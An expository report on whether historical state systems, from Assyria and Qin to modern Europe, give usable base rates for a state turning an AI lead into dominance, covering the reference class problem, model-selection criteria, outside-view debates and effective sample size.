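# Historical state systems as base rates for AI-enabled dominance: the reference class problem

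## What does the historical record count, and why apply it to AI?

A state system is a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account in war and diplomacy. The Greek cities of the fifth century BC and the Persian Empire formed one such system, and the warring kingdoms of ancient China formed another. Since the nineteenth century, a single system has covered the globe. Some systems stayed balanced for centuries, with two or more leading states and none able to control the rest, which most scholars of international relations call a balance of power. In other systems, one state became dominant. This was hegemony if the state gained effective control over the foreign policy of most of the others, and universal empire if it absorbed all or nearly all of them. Unipolarity is a weaker form of dominance than either, in which one state is far stronger than any other but does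 not necessarily control them. The usual example is the position of the United States after the Cold War.

Several scholars have counted how often each of these arrangements occurred in the historical record. Such counts give a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. Insurers price a new driver's policy from the accident rate of earlier drivers, and forecasters do something similar when an event has no history of its own. No state has yet drawn well ahead of the others in artificial intelligence and turned that lead into military and economic strength, so nobody has seen whether it would come to control them or whether they would stop it. But many states have drawn ahead of their neighbours by other means, and historians know roughly what became of them. Whether those states make a fair comparison depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past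 cases from which the base rate comes. To understand that choice, it helps to know what the existing counts contain.

The best-known theory in the field predicts that states will balance against a potential hegemon. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who gave the theory its standard modern form in 1979, held that a state approaching dominance alarms the others, who then arm, copy its methods and ally against it. States can instead bandwagon, which means siding with the potential hegemon for safety or profit, but Waltz expected balancing to prevail nearly always, in Europe and elsewhere. He wrote that hegemony leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested this claim in *The Balance of Power in World History*.

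### Forty systems, counted by the decade

The three editors objected that scholars had built the theory on modern European history and then kept testing it there. European cases might refute the theory, they argued, but could never show that it holds anywhere else. So they and six colleagues studied systems that were older, far from Europe, or both.

The book contains eight case studies. They deal with:

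- Assyria and its neighbours in the Middle East, 900–600 BC
- the Greek cities and Persia in the fifth century BC
- the Mediterranean crisis of about 201–200 BC, which opened the Greek east to Rome
- the Roman constitution and its part in Rome's expansion
- India from about 600 to 232 BC
- China in the centuries before its unification
- the state systems of the Americas, AD 1400–1800
- East Asia, AD 1300–1900

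The eight studies cover seven systems, because two of them concern Rome. The editors report that these cases resulted in hegemony "over and over again". Assyria came to dominate the Middle East and Rome the Mediterranean, and the kingdom of Qin conquered its last Chinese rival in 221 BC.

These eight cases do not give a base rate of eight out of eight. The companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), argued that the selection of cases hardly mattered because it was testing a universal claim, which any serious counterexample refutes. That is a sound way to test a universal claim, but counterexamples don't show how often the claim fails. Estimating that would also require counting the cases in which it held.

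Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) describes a survey of more than forty systems over 7,500 years. Alongside case studies, the survey used a database that its editors say covers most of known international history. They counted the decades that systems spent under each polarity, that is, with one, two or more leading powers. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was the exception in never having been dominated by a single power. Most systems of several states also drifted towards dominance by one over time.

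The "about half" figure counts decades in the life of each system, so an empire that lasts four centuries contributes forty decades of imbalance even though its rivals failed to stop it only once. The figure therefore measures how much of history people spent under a dominant power. A forecast about AI needs something closer to how often a balanced system becomes unbalanced in a given period. The unbalanced half also includes unipolarity. The editors conclude that unipolarity "is a normal circumstance in world history", which is a weaker claim than saying that conquest is normal.

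Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one unit's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how much of the system a state controls in this way. As a rule of thumb, they classify a whole system as hierarchic once a single unit dominates most of it politically and militarily. Rome is their example. Even at its height, the empire had neighbours it did not control, including the Picts in Scotland, the larger German tribes and, to the east, the highly advanced Parthian Empire. Kaufman and colleagues reason that if such a system still counted as anarchic, every system would.

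*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2009) challenged the 2007 findings in the journal that had published them, and the original authors replied. A review essay, *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), is more useful for the count itself. Nexon reviewed four recent books on the subject and found strong grounds in them for denying that balance is the normal condition of international politics. In a summary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he added that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which threatened states behave much as Waltz described but the system does not necessarily end up balanced. That defence preserves the theory's account of how states behave but does not change the tally of outcomes, which is what a forecaster of dominance needs.

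### Three thousand years of East Asia

David Wilkinson is a political scientist who spent decades cataloguing what he calls world systems or civilizations. In *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, Wilkinson (1999) assigned the system one of seven polarity labels at 25-year intervals. The system began in the Yellow River basin and at its greatest extent included China, Korea, Mongolia, Tibet and much of Southeast Asia. For each date, he wrote a short narrative of who ruled, fought and paid tribute to whom, and then chose the label. He had earlier coded the same history at 100-year and 50-year intervals.

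He published the series without totals. Added up, the 116 codings come to this:

| Configuration | What it means in Wilkinson's scheme | Codings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal empire | One state encompasses the whole system | 12 | 10% |
| Hegemonic | One great power oversees subject states that keep their internal autonomy | 11 | 9% |
| Unipolar | One great power, without influence to match, among states not subject to it | 34 | 29% |
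| Bipolar | Two great powers | 14 | 12% |
| Tripolar | Three great powers | 11 | 9% |
| Multipolar | More than three great powers | 32 | 28% |
| Nonpolar | Many very small states and no great power | 2 | 2% |

The top three rows, all with a single outstanding power, sum to 57, and so do the three rows with two or more great powers. This matches the even split across forty systems, but it is weak confirmation because Kaufman and colleagues say they build partly on Wilkinson's work.

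Wilkinson concluded that no configuration should be called normal. His data did not support the theory that multipolarity is the usual state of a world system, or the rival theories that hegemony or universal empire is. He had reached the same conclusion in his earlier study of India. He did find "stability epochs", long stretches in which one type of arrangement prevailed. All eighteen codings from 725 to 300 BC have two or more great powers, as do all fourteen from AD 925 to 1250. By contrast, 21 of the 24 codings from 1275 to 1850 have a single dominant power. Someone judging from the previous two hundred years would have called a balance of power normal in the twelfth century, but not in 1750.

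The fifteenth century shows how the coding works and how fast the label can change. In 1400 the Ming dynasty was the only great power and Korea was its vassal, but Vietnam, Cambodia and the Thai kingdom of Ayuthia were independent, so Wilkinson coded the system as unipolar. Ming armies conquered Vietnam in 1407, and by 1425 the Jurchens of Manchuria were also paying tribute, so he coded that year as hegemonic. In 1449 the Oirat Mongols heavily defeated the Ming and captured the emperor, and he coded 1450 as bipolar. By 1475 the system was unipolar again.

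A series coded every 25 years can miss changes that fast. Qin's unification of China is probably the most famous case of a balance collapsing into an empire, but the series doesn't record it as a universal empire. Wilkinson codes the system as hegemonic in 225 BC and bipolar in 200 BC, and the short-lived Qin empire rose and fell between those dates. The first date he codes as universal empire is 100 BC.

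The hegemonic row has a different weakness. Eight of its eleven entries, covering the first eight dates of the series, belong to one regime, the early Zhou dynasty. Wilkinson warns that the chronology before 841 BC remains extremely unsettled, and that the hundreds of "states" the Zhou supposedly destroyed or subjugated were probably clusters of villages. Without the early Zhou, there are three hegemonic entries, spread over the next 2,700 years of East Asian history.

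Even so, the series is good enough to correct the common impression that China stayed unified after 221 BC. Of Wilkinson's 83 codings after the unification, 39 have two or more great powers, including unbroken multipolar runs from AD 400 to 525 and from 1025 to 1225. The Oxford University Press essay, by contrast, describes the unification as permanent, with no later relapse into a struggle among several states. Some of the difference arises because Wilkinson's system includes the steppe and its armies. Still, China's status as the exemplary case of lasting empire needs some qualification if it had no single dominant power for nearly half of its later history.

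### From the counts to AI

Around 2000, political scientists were puzzled that other powers had done so little to balance against the United States, and Kaufman and colleagues studied the ancient world largely to help explain American primacy. The scholars who made these counts were not thinking about AI, so applying their results to it requires a further argument. This report reconstructs that argument from the historical findings rather than taking it from a particular author.

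1. Dominance by one power was common. It took up roughly half of the recorded time of state systems.
2. Balancing is therefore unreliable. The states in those systems had every reason to stop a rising power, and often they failed.
3. A large lead in AI would give one state the sort of advantage over its rivals that earlier hegemons drew from land, population or administration.
4. So a state with such a lead might well come to dominate, and nobody should count on the others to prevent it.

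The first step is about as secure as anything in this field. The second follows only in part, because time spent under dominance is a poor measure of how often balancing failed. The early Zhou hegemony, for example, accounts for eight codings of dominance but no observed failure of balancing, because it was already in place when the series began. The record does support a more modest version of the second step, that balancing sometimes fails, and in many different settings. A forecaster who puts the chance of failure near zero is relying on theory against the evidence.

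Balancing may also fail abruptly. According to *Collections* (2023), on the history blog ACOUP, most smaller states gain by opposing the leading power as long as balancing is possible. Once it becomes impossible, they all gain by joining that power, in the hope of surviving as clients with some autonomy left. Applied to AI, this would mean that a leader need not defeat every rival if the rivals conclude that resistance is hopeless. These incentives can reverse just as fast. When Assyrian power faltered in the late seventh century BC, its subjects and neighbours again had an interest in opposing it, and the empire was gone within three decades. *U.S. Hegemony* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) finds that in most complex world systems, one polity rose over the others, held its peak for a while and declined. The historical base rate is thus largely one of dominance that ended, and step 4 does not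 cover how long AI-based dominance would last.

The argument depends most on step 3, but the counts support that step least, because neither Wilkinson's labels nor a tally of decades records why a state pulled ahead. A forecaster who applies the half-and-half figure to AI assumes that the source of a lead makes little difference, or that the differences cancel out.

Modern Europe supports the opposite inference. According to the Oxford University Press essay's case for Waltz, states sought lasting domination of the European system for about a thousand years, and balancing defeated them. Coalitions wore down Louis XIV and Napoleon, and a larger one destroyed Nazi Germany. Several of these states had advantages in population, organisation or military method, but their rivals copied what they could and pooled their strength to make up for the rest. Today's global system grew directly out of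 the European one and inherited its diplomacy, so on this view Europe is a better guide than Assyria. If so, a state that pulled ahead in AI should expect its rivals to copy it and ally against it, and should expect to lose its lead or be unable to use it for conquest.

The argument has some force, since a forecaster may reasonably give more weight to the cases most like the present, and Europe resembles the present in ways that Bronze Age China does not. But it rests on a single, unusual system. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that Europe's result may be unusual because new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering from the edges in time to oppose whoever was winning at the centre. If that is what preserved the European balance, its long record reflects the supply of outsiders more than the strength of balancing itself.

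A forecaster who pools every known state system would conclude that dominance occurs about half the time, while one who looks only at Europe would conclude that it never lasts long. More historical research will not close a gap this large, because the gap comes from the choice of cases.

### Dominance over most, and dominance over all

Both inferences also rely on a loose sense of "dominate". People who worry about a runaway lead in AI often mean something very strong by the word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. No state in either count had such a lead.

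Under the rule of "most", Rome's system is hierarchic and its centuries count as dominance, even though Parthia remained independent. That coding is sensible for studying whether balances of power last, but Parthia's independence is important for a study of AI. A present-day state that controlled most others but not one advanced rival would be a hegemon in the historical sense. It would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense unless it could also overcome that rival.

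East Asian dominance was often looser still. The Oxford University Press essay describes Chinese rulers who, with a few exceptions, did not try to conquer Korea, Japan or Vietnam and instead accepted ceremony and an exchange of gifts for tribute. Vietnam won back its independence from the Ming in 1428 and promptly sent them a formal submission. Wilkinson notes that one history describes Korea as an unswervingly loyal vassal, while another describes its vassalage as "only nominal". Even his strongest category, universal empire, includes periods of incomplete control. He codes AD 1350 as a universal empire under the Mongol Yuan dynasty, though his notes for that date list Tibet, Vietnam, Cambodia and Kashgaria as independent and Manchuria as in revolt. He also codes 1800 as a universal empire, under Qing China, whose armies the Burmese had routed a generation earlier. Britain, France and the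 rest of what Wilkinson calls the Central system were wholly outside the East Asian system in 1800 and absorbed it within about sixty years.

The stricter the definition of dominance, the less often it appears in Wilkinson's East Asia. One outstanding power appears in 57 of the 116 codings. In 23 of those, it also controls or absorbs the others by his loose standard. He judged the empire universal in 12 of the 23, but no state dominated the world in any of the codings.

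## What is the reference class problem?

The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many classes, the outcome is more frequent in some than in others, and the frequencies alone don't show which one to use. For example, an insurer might be pricing a car policy for a nineteen-year-old who lives in a village and drives an old van. Suppose 10% of teenage drivers have an accident in a given year, compared with 4% of drivers who live in villages and 2% of van owners. The customer belongs to all three groups, and each rate is accurate for its group, but they can't all be her chance of an accident.

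The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, is deciding whether to go. Both statistics can be true, but neither measures how living there affects English people with tuberculosis.

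Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the problem, advised in 1949 that a forecaster should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A company that had already insured thousands of teenage van drivers in villages would price the new policy from their records and ignore the wider groups. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule but says that only relevant features should narrow the class. A feature is relevant if the outcome tends to vary with it. Age is probably relevant and the customer's house number isn't, so splitting the drivers by house number would discard data without improving the estimate.

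The advice fails when the narrow classes are nearly empty, because narrowing the class then makes its rate less reliable. The standard error of an average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true value, shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Suppose that 20 of 40 past states became dominant. If the cases are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 34% to 66%. If a class has only one member, and that member did not become dominant, the interval runs from 0% to 97.5%.

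No past state has had a large lead in AI in a nuclear-armed world. The narrowest class is therefore empty, and a forecaster has to drop some features to find any cases. Someone who lists four relevant features can form sixteen classes by requiring or ignoring each one. Many pairs of these classes overlap without one containing the other, as English people and people with tuberculosis do. Reichenbach held that when two such classes conflict and nobody has statistics for the overlap, one should collect those statistics before drawing any inference. A doctor could do this for English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, but nobody can collect records of states with large AI leads until such states exist. Franklin says the problem is unsolved when statistics for the overlap are missing, though he adds that the choice of class hardly matters if the classes give similar estimates.

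### Why changing the theory of probability does not help

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't treat it as a frequency.

Frequentists define a probability as how often an outcome occurs in a class, so they can't assign a probability without choosing a class. Laplace's classical interpretation divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, an AI leader's chance of dominance is one half if the possibilities are that it dominates or doesn't, but one third if they are that it dominates, meets a successful coalition or declines of its own accord. On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes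 with the evidence one chooses to include. Propensity theorists regard probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but any real situation is an instance of many kinds of set-up.

Subjectivists, who regard probability as a rational person's degree of belief, have a better chance of avoiding the problem. The most permissive subjectivists require only that a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability, so a forecaster could put the chance of AI dominance at 1% or 90% without breaking any rule. Hájek called accounts like this "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. Stricter subjectivists require beliefs to match known frequencies where these exist, but they face the reference class problem again because they have to say which frequencies to match.

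Hájek separated a metaphysical form of the problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what the probability of a single event could even be, given that it changes with the class. He thought he could dissolve this. Textbooks usually start from the unconditional probability of an event, P(A), and define the probability of A given B from it:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

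Hájek treated conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability. On this view, "the probability that this driver has an accident" is incomplete until we say what it is conditional on, much as "Leeds is to the north" is incomplete until we say what it is north of. The probability given that she is a teenager and the probability given that she lives in a village are different quantities, so they can have different values without contradiction.

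Hájek conceded that his proposal leaves open the epistemological question of which of these probabilities a person should rely on. A forecaster can accept that the probability of dominance given "a state system" differs from its probability given "a system like modern Europe", but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing dominance needs one number. The natural candidate is the probability given everything the forecaster knows. Since no past case fits all of that knowledge, no past frequency corresponds to this probability. Hájek's proposal gives the forecaster a reason to state the condition whenever quoting a base rate, but no method for choosing the condition.

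### Statistical remedies

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, looks for a way to choose a reference class in court, where opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to pick the class that suits them. Cheng imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the exposure doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant's lawyers point out that she smokes. If the jury tries to be fair by using every fact about her, she is the only person left in the class.

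Cheng addresses the problem by treating a reference class as a statistical model. A very narrow class is like a curve that passes close to every point on a graph. It fits the random noise in those points, so it predicts new ones badly. A very broad class is like a straight line drawn through data that clearly curve. Statisticians have criteria that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity, and a court could use them to compare the classes that the two sides propose.

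According to Franklin, Cheng recommends the Akaike information criterion or something like it. The usual formula is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower score is better. As an invented example, suppose that twenty of forty state systems ended in dominance and that Europe was one of the twenty that did not. A single rate for all forty scores 57.5. Giving Europe its own rate improves the fit slightly but adds a second estimated quantity, which raises the score to 58.0, so Europe should stay in the pool, though only by a trivial margin.

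Now suppose that the forty cases are bids for dominance instead of whole systems, that twenty succeeded, and that all five European bids failed. Separate rates now score 51.8 against 57.5 for the single rate, so the criterion favors putting Europe in its own class. The two calculations describe the same European history but count it in different units, so someone has to decide what a case is before the criterion can compare classes.

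Cheng also acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, so the criteria can only rank the classes that people propose. That is enough for a court, which only has to decide between the parties. A forecaster of AI dominance has a more serious problem. The criteria score a feature by how much it helps predict outcomes in the data, and no past case included a large AI lead, so its effect can't be calculated.

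Relevance then becomes a matter of judgement. Franklin discusses *United States v. Shonubi*, in which the court had to estimate how much heroin a smuggler had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. It was reasonable to think the amount was related to his being a Nigerian drug courier at that airport, but not to his day job as a toll collector. Franklin would test such beliefs through expert committees or cross-examination rather than statistical formulas. Beliefs about whether Rome resembles an AI leader in relevant ways need similar scrutiny.

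*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a more recent result that is encouraging for people who make many predictions. It covers cases such as a hospital with two models that predict which patients will need readmission. Both models match the known rates in every group that anyone has checked, yet they often disagree about particular patients. The hospital can treat the patients to whom the first model gives a much higher risk than the second as a new reference class, and look up how many of them came back. The two models' average predictions for this group are far apart, so at least one model must be far from the true rate. The hospital corrects that model, which reduces its error, and then looks for further disagreements, including patients to whom the second model gives the higher risk. Error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and by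 then the two models seldom disagree by much. In one illustration, bringing them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 records.

All of this depends on having outcomes to check. Roth and Tolbert say that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual prediction, and AI dominance is an individual prediction. If one analyst puts its probability at 50% and another at 5%, there is no group of similar cases to test who is closer. Even if AI dominance happened, it would not show who was closer, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

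### One state in five classes

A hypothetical state whose AI systems are far better than any rival's, and which has a head start of some years in putting them to military and economic use, fits into at least five reference classes. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the answer changes with the class chosen, and they are not estimates.

| Reference class | What the class contains | Illustrative chance of dominance |
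|---|---|---|
| All state systems | More than forty systems, with a dominant power in about half of the recorded decades | 50% |
| Modern Europe | Repeated bids for control of the continent, none with lasting success | 3% |
| The world since 1945 | One system, in which no state has controlled the foreign policy of most others | 5% |
| States with a large technological lead | Cases as different as Spain in the Americas and industrial Britain | 25% |
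| Unipolar powers | States already far stronger than any other | 35% |

The state is the same in every row, but the highest figure is more than sixteen times the lowest. The five figures average about 24%, but that average depends on which classes the list includes. Adding nuclear-armed states as a sixth class, at 0% because none has come to dominate the world, would bring the average below 20%.

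The rows also differ in what they assume. The 50% in the first row is a share of time rather than a success rate. The third row is the closest to the present, but it covers only one system, so its eight decades are not eight separate trials. Its base rate also depends on whether "dominance" includes unipolarity, since the United States after the Cold War is a clear case of it.

In the fourth row, the rate depends heavily on whom the leader is ahead of. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, but Britain's industrial lead never gave it control of France or Russia. An analyst who counts only leads over states of similar standing will get a much lower rate than one who includes colonial conquests, and both choices are defensible.

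To use the fifth row, a forecaster must assume that an AI lead has already made the state far stronger than all the others, which is a large part of what the forecaster wanted to know. Membership of this class is also disputed. William Wohlforth, an editor of the 2007 volume, and Stephen Brooks argue that the present system is still unipolar, partly on the grounds that other states have neither formed alliances nor armed themselves enough to constrain the United States. An essay on the Cato Institute's website rejects their argument and calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Whoever is right, if the absence of balancing helps to qualify a state as unipolar, then a low rate of balancing against unipolar states is partly a product of the definition.

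### Refuting a theory and estimating a frequency

Kaufman and colleagues make a reference class argument when they object to relying on European cases. They apply it even to the contemporary system, which they describe as the successor to modern Europe's.

The same objection seems to apply to their premodern cases, so the victories of Assyria cannot show that balancing would fail today any more than the defeat of Louis XIV can show that it would succeed. The book's introduction gives reasons to doubt that premodern state systems resemble today's. Following the political scientist Robert Gilpin, the editors note that power and wealth in agricultural societies came directly from control of land, so a state that conquered more land grew stronger. Scholars disagree about whether conquest is still profitable. The editors also set aside a school of theory about international organisations because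 they found no important ones in the ancient world.

Their best answer is that a single counterexample refutes a universal theory, so Assyria counts against the theory even if it does not resemble the present. But suppose that balancing preserved 95 out of 100 state systems. A book about the other five would refute the universal theory, but a forecaster would still give balancing a 95% chance of preserving the next system. The refutation shows only that balancing is not certain to work.

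Kaufman and colleagues also make claims about frequency, such as that unipolarity is a normal circumstance in world history. These claims cannot be defended as counterexamples, so anyone who applies them to American primacy or to AI has to argue that the old systems resemble the present one in the ways that matter. The editors demanded the same argument from people who generalise from Europe.

A defender of balancing theory can respond by narrowing it. The introduction cites a typology by the political scientist Jack Levy in which some versions of the theory apply only to systems of neighbouring states on land, with no offshore power able to intervene. Counterexamples from other kinds of system would not refute these versions. Kaufman and colleagues reply that most of their systems were contiguous most of the time, so the failures of balancing count against the narrower theory too. Even if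 the narrower theory held, it would be of little use here, because it doesn't apply to the United States and China, the leading states in AI, which are separated by the Pacific.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

People who forecast AI describe the same disagreement as one between the "outside view" and the "inside view". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues used "outside view" for a forecast that ignores the details of the case and relies on the statistics of similar cases, while an "inside view" reasons from the details. The outside view has a good reputation because people who plan a project from its details tend to underestimate how long it will take.

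The economist Robin Hanson extended the method to AI. He put advanced AI in the same class as the earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. He expected another, faster jump, but thought it unlikely that one small project would take over the world. People who favor using past patterns argue partly that detailed stories about an unprecedented technology are easy to invent and hard to check, and that someone who may reject every comparison because this time is different can defend almost any forecast.

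Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson on these questions in 2008, replied that a few transitions with a surface resemblance do not make a reference class. The outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as when a student who has handed in twenty essays late promises the next one on time. It is much less useful when the causes have changed. By this standard, a reference class needs a large sample and an especially close analogy between the old cases and the new one, and anything looser is just reasoning by analogy.

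*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) proposed dropping the phrase altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, had noticed people using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the good record of forecasting from statistics gave unearned credit to the other methods called by the same name. He also objected to the claim that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has seen AI rise rapidly past human ability. He called this backwards, since the outside view would work far better if such a rise had happened many times before. He did not object to reference classes themselves, but wanted people to name the method they were using.

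One reviewer of the post disagreed, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another reader kept using both terms, "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth model an outside view had overstated the strength of the reasoning behind it.

The historical record of state systems does not meet the stricter standard either. It includes a few dozen systems that are loosely analogous to the AI case, but narrowing the class to unipolar powers in the nuclear age, which are a closer analogy, leaves at most one member. In Kokotajlo's vocabulary, comparing Rome or Qin to a state with an AI lead is an analogy, and anyone who makes it has to argue that the features they share are the ones that produced dominance. Hanson's worry applies to forecasters who discard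 the record and rely instead on a detailed account of how an AI lead would turn into control over other states, because there are no past cases to check that account against.

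## How much independent evidence do a few dozen systems contain?

The number of cases in the historical record depends on what counts as a case. Wilkinson (2004), in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, coded the ancient Near East every ten years, using the seven labels he had used for East Asia. Two or more great powers appear in 57 of the 81 codings, and a single great power without control over the others appears in 21. Only three codings, from 1380 to 1360 BC, have a hegemon, which was Egypt. This history yields at least four base rates for hegemony:

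- Counted by system, the rate is 100%, because the only system in the series became hegemonic at some point.
- Counted by time, it is just under 4%, or three codings in 81.
- Counted by bid, it is one in eight. Egypt, the Hittites and Assyria rose above their rivals eight times between them, and one of those rises led straight to hegemony.
- Counted by transition, it is one new hegemony in about 770 years without one, which implies a chance of about 2.6% in any 20 years.

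All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate by system depends heavily on the length of the period studied. If a system has a 3% chance of becoming hegemonic in any 20 years, it has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 600 years, and is almost certain to do so in 3,000. A finding that most ancient systems became hegemonic may therefore reflect the length of ancient history as much as the weakness of balancing.

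The rate by bid suits someone who already assumes that a state with a lead in AI would try to dominate the others. Someone who doesn't assume this has to multiply the rate by the chance of an attempt. Calculating the rate requires a list of failed bids, which is harder to compile than a list of successes. Napoleon's bid is easy to recognize, but a king who gave up after one lost battle may look like an ordinary raider. If the list omits such failures, the success rate comes out too high.

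Even the rate by transition depends on where the series ends. Wilkinson describes his end point of 700 BC as arbitrary. Assyria captured the Egyptian city of Memphis in 671 BC, and Kaufman and colleagues treat Assyria as a clear case of dominance. Coding another half-century might have added a second hegemony and roughly doubled the rate.

### Time spent in hegemony and the chance of entering it

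If no state controls the world at the start, a forecast for the next 20 years needs a transition rate, which is how often balanced systems become hegemonic per unit of time. That rate can differ greatly from the share of decades that systems spent in hegemony.

Suppose that historians have records of 3,000 system-years of balance, where a system-year is one system observed for one year, and that hegemony began five times. The rate is 5/3,000, or one transition per 600 years. The chance of at least one transition in 20 years is

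1 − e^(−20/600) ≈ 3.3%.

If each of the five hegemonies also lasted 600 years, these systems spent half their history under a hegemon. If balanced periods and hegemonies instead lasted 60 years each on average, the share is still half, but the chance of a transition in 20 years is 28%. The finding that dominance took up about half of recorded history is compatible with either rate of transition.

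Wilkinson's East Asian series allows a rough estimate from real data. It has 116 codings, and so 115 steps from one date to the next, 25 years later. Sorted by where they started and ended, the steps look like this:

| Situation at the start | Steps | Hegemony or universal empire 25 years later | Unipolarity 25 years later | No single leading power 25 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more great powers | 57 | 1 | 12 | 44 |
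| Unipolarity | 34 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Hegemony or universal empire | 22 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| No great power | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

East Asia was under hegemony or universal empire in 20% of the codings, but only one of the 57 steps that began with several great powers ended in either. That step ran from AD 725 to 750, and by 775 the system had three great powers again. In the other ten shifts to hegemony or empire, one state was already far ahead of the rest at the previous coding. Of the 25-year steps that began in unipolarity, 29% ended in hegemony or empire.

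India had a similar pattern. Wilkinson and Tsirel (2006), in *Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations in the "Longue Durée" of the South Asian World System*, studied a series running from 500 BC to AD 1800. At first sight, a power structure's age made no difference to its chance of ending. But some structures were more stable than others, and what came next depended on the current one. Changes tended to pass through bipolarity or unipolarity. The Near East was less orderly, since it was coded as multipolar only ten years before Egypt's hegemony of 1380 BC.

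A forecaster therefore can't apply one transition rate to every starting point. Brooks and Wohlforth consider the present system still unipolar, which would put it in the second row of the table. If the United States and China are counted as two great powers, it would belong in the top row. Even if East Asian rates still held today, the chance of hegemony would differ more than fifteenfold depending on how one classifies the present system.

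### How wide the estimates are

These rates come from very few events. One way to express the resulting uncertainty is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If h of n independent systems became hegemonic, the posterior mean of the underlying rate is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Five hegemonies in eight systems give a mean of 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.86, so hegemony could plausibly occur in a minority of systems or in a large majority of them.

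One disputed case can shift the estimate. If historians concluded that one of the five hegemons never really controlled its neighbours, the mean would fall to 0.50 and the interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.79. Such a dispute is plausible, because Chinese control over Vietnam and Korea was often loose.

Transition rates are no more precise. Five transitions in 3,000 system-years are compatible with a 20-year chance of transition from about 1% to 7.5%. For the East Asian steps that began with several great powers, the 95% interval for the 25-year chance of hegemony or empire is almost zero to about 9%, and for those that began with unipolarity it is about 15% to 47%.

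All of these intervals are too narrow because they assume the cases are independent. Of the ten East Asian transitions from unipolarity, four belong to the Han dynasty and three to the Qing. Wilkinson judged the Qing a universal empire in 1700 and again in 1800, but only unipolar in 1725, when the Oirat Mongols were fighting them to a stalemate in Kashgaria. One dynasty crossing the same threshold several times is poor evidence of how other leading states would fare.

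### Decades that repeat one another

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients from a few clinics. Patients at one clinic share doctors and local habits, so the tenth patient adds less information than the first. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give as much information as the dependent cases observed. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, explain that the effective sample size is close to the number of patients when the clinic makes no difference to the outcome, and approaches the number of clinics when patients within each clinic are very similar.

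The usual approximation is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of observations and m is the number in each cluster (a clinic or a state system). The symbol ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 1 if all observations in a cluster are identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than observations from different clusters. The denominator is called the design effect, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method.

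Littenberg and MacLean's data on 8,808 people with diabetes at 73 practices in and around Vermont show how large the correction can be. Whether a patient had taken a routine kidney test on time depended a good deal on the practice, with a correlation of 0.288 between patients at the same practice. At roughly 120 patients per practice, the 8,808 records are worth about 250 independent ones for that question.

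If a hypothetical historical data set contains 300 decades, 50 from each of six systems, and the correlation between decades in the same system is 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/25.5, or about 12. If half of the decades were hegemonic, an analyst who treated all 300 as independent would report an interval of 44% to 56%. With 12 independent cases, the interval is about 25% to 75%.

Coding the same six systems every five years would double the observations to 600, but the effective sample size would remain about 12. Adding six more systems of 50 decades each would raise it to about 24. Very long series therefore make the historical record look rich but add little to the effective sample size. Wilkinson's move from 100-year to 25-year intervals gave a much better picture of East Asia but did not add another system.

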